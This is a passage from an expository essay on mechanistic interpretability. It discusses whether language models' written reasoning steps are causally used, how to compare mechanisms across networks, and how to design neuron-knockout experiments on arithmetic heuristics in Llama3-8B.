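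If changing one reasoning step or removing one heuristic has little effect, the model may still have been using it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of cases, no change to a single step made a meaningful difference to whether the model could still reach the answer. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, because the model can recover what it needs from the other steps. Similarly, removing one heuristic from Llama3-8B often left enough others to find the answer.

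A wrong answer after an intervention is weak evidence, since almost any damage can cause one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses interventions with a known target answer, as in the test for a borrow in 226 − 68. It also runs an ordinary text-editing test on the same problems to measure how much the two tests disagree.

There is also evidence that a model does not switch to a separate mechanism when it writes out its reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing. Removing the features common to both had almost the same effect on the written reasoning as removing every feature active during it. Features active only during written reasoning added nothing further.

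This result fits a model that applies the same shared heuristics each time, with the ordered text determining what it applies them to. It would also fit a model that settles on the answer directly and then writes plausible steps leading to it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to change the text and the shared features independently. Until someone has done this for a given task, it is safest to treat the written procedure as a hypothesis about the model's method that needs almost as much testing as the activations do, even though it is easier to read.

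### Compact theories and stricter tests

Researchers disagree about how well trained networks can be understood. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic. They predict a mathematical theory of training, not a short algorithm for each task. The theory would describe broad properties of networks, much as physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its volume without following every molecule. They say interpretability researchers believe that a network has an understandable internal mechanism, and they compare that research to biology and place it roughly at Marr's algorithmic level.

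Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour common to many systems should depend only on what those systems share, so it should have a simpler description than any one of them. The circular representations of numbers found repeatedly in studies of addition could be an example. A theory might explain why networks represent numbers on circles without identifying the particular neurons that Llama3-8B uses in its heuristic for multiples of 13. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that how similar networks appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

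Another approach tests whether two models use the same method without describing it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls this interpretive equivalence. The procedure makes altered copies of each model by changing only components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the method intact. It then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own altered copy more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if the model's own copy is closer only half the time, which means the two models are indistinguishable, and 0 if the copy is always closer.

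The researchers first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. They built six versions of a program that checks whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four versions sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of networks with the same program got high scores, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two families.

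For arithmetic, researchers could use the procedure to compare Llama3-8B with small networks built to subtract in columns or to add on circles. A high score would be a useful clue even if nobody had listed the model's rules. However, researchers would have to find the circuit first, and the procedure compares activations only up to a linear transformation. If every candidate scored low, we still wouldn't know the model's method, only that it resembles none of the ones we thought of.

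Even a correct description of one mechanism may not be enough to predict how the model behaves, because other mechanisms can outweigh that one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes language models as a "motley mix" in which good procedures, shallow shortcuts and memorised answers work in parallel. For example, researchers have found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but the model is still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible. An explanation of Othello-GPT's play that was accurate for most of a game would fail in the last few moves, when the model relies less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are left.

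The paper concludes that good performance does not justify giving such a model the trust we would give someone who works from a few principles, since we cannot tell from the outside which mechanism was responsible. This seems right if performance is the only evidence. But a mixture of mechanisms can still be reliable. The network that adds on five circles is a mixture, and it gets nearly every sum right. A mixture becomes unreliable when its mechanisms fail on the same inputs or when one overrides the others when it shouldn't, and researchers can look for both problems.

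In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise treating the choice of unit (neuron, feature or circuit) as a hypothesis to test against the alternatives. They also distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. When scientists temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden breakdown therefore does not show that the region is indispensable. The results of knocking out heuristic neurons could be misread in the same way.

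Hu and colleagues also describe a mouse experiment that could be adapted to study the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B. Neurons on both sides of a mouse's brain prepare its next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover, which showed that each side can restore the other. A researcher could similarly remove two groups of heuristic neurons from the model, first separately and then together, to find out whether they back each other up.

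A test of whether two groups compensate for each other should measure their contributions to the logits rather than accuracy. Suppose the logit of 158 is 10 above that of its nearest rival, and each group contributes 6 to the lead. Removing either group leaves a lead of 4, so the model still answers correctly, but removing both puts 158 behind by 2. Judged by accuracy, the groups would seem to compensate for each other, although their contributions simply add up. If one group does compensate for the loss of the other, its contribution should rise above 6 when the other is removed.
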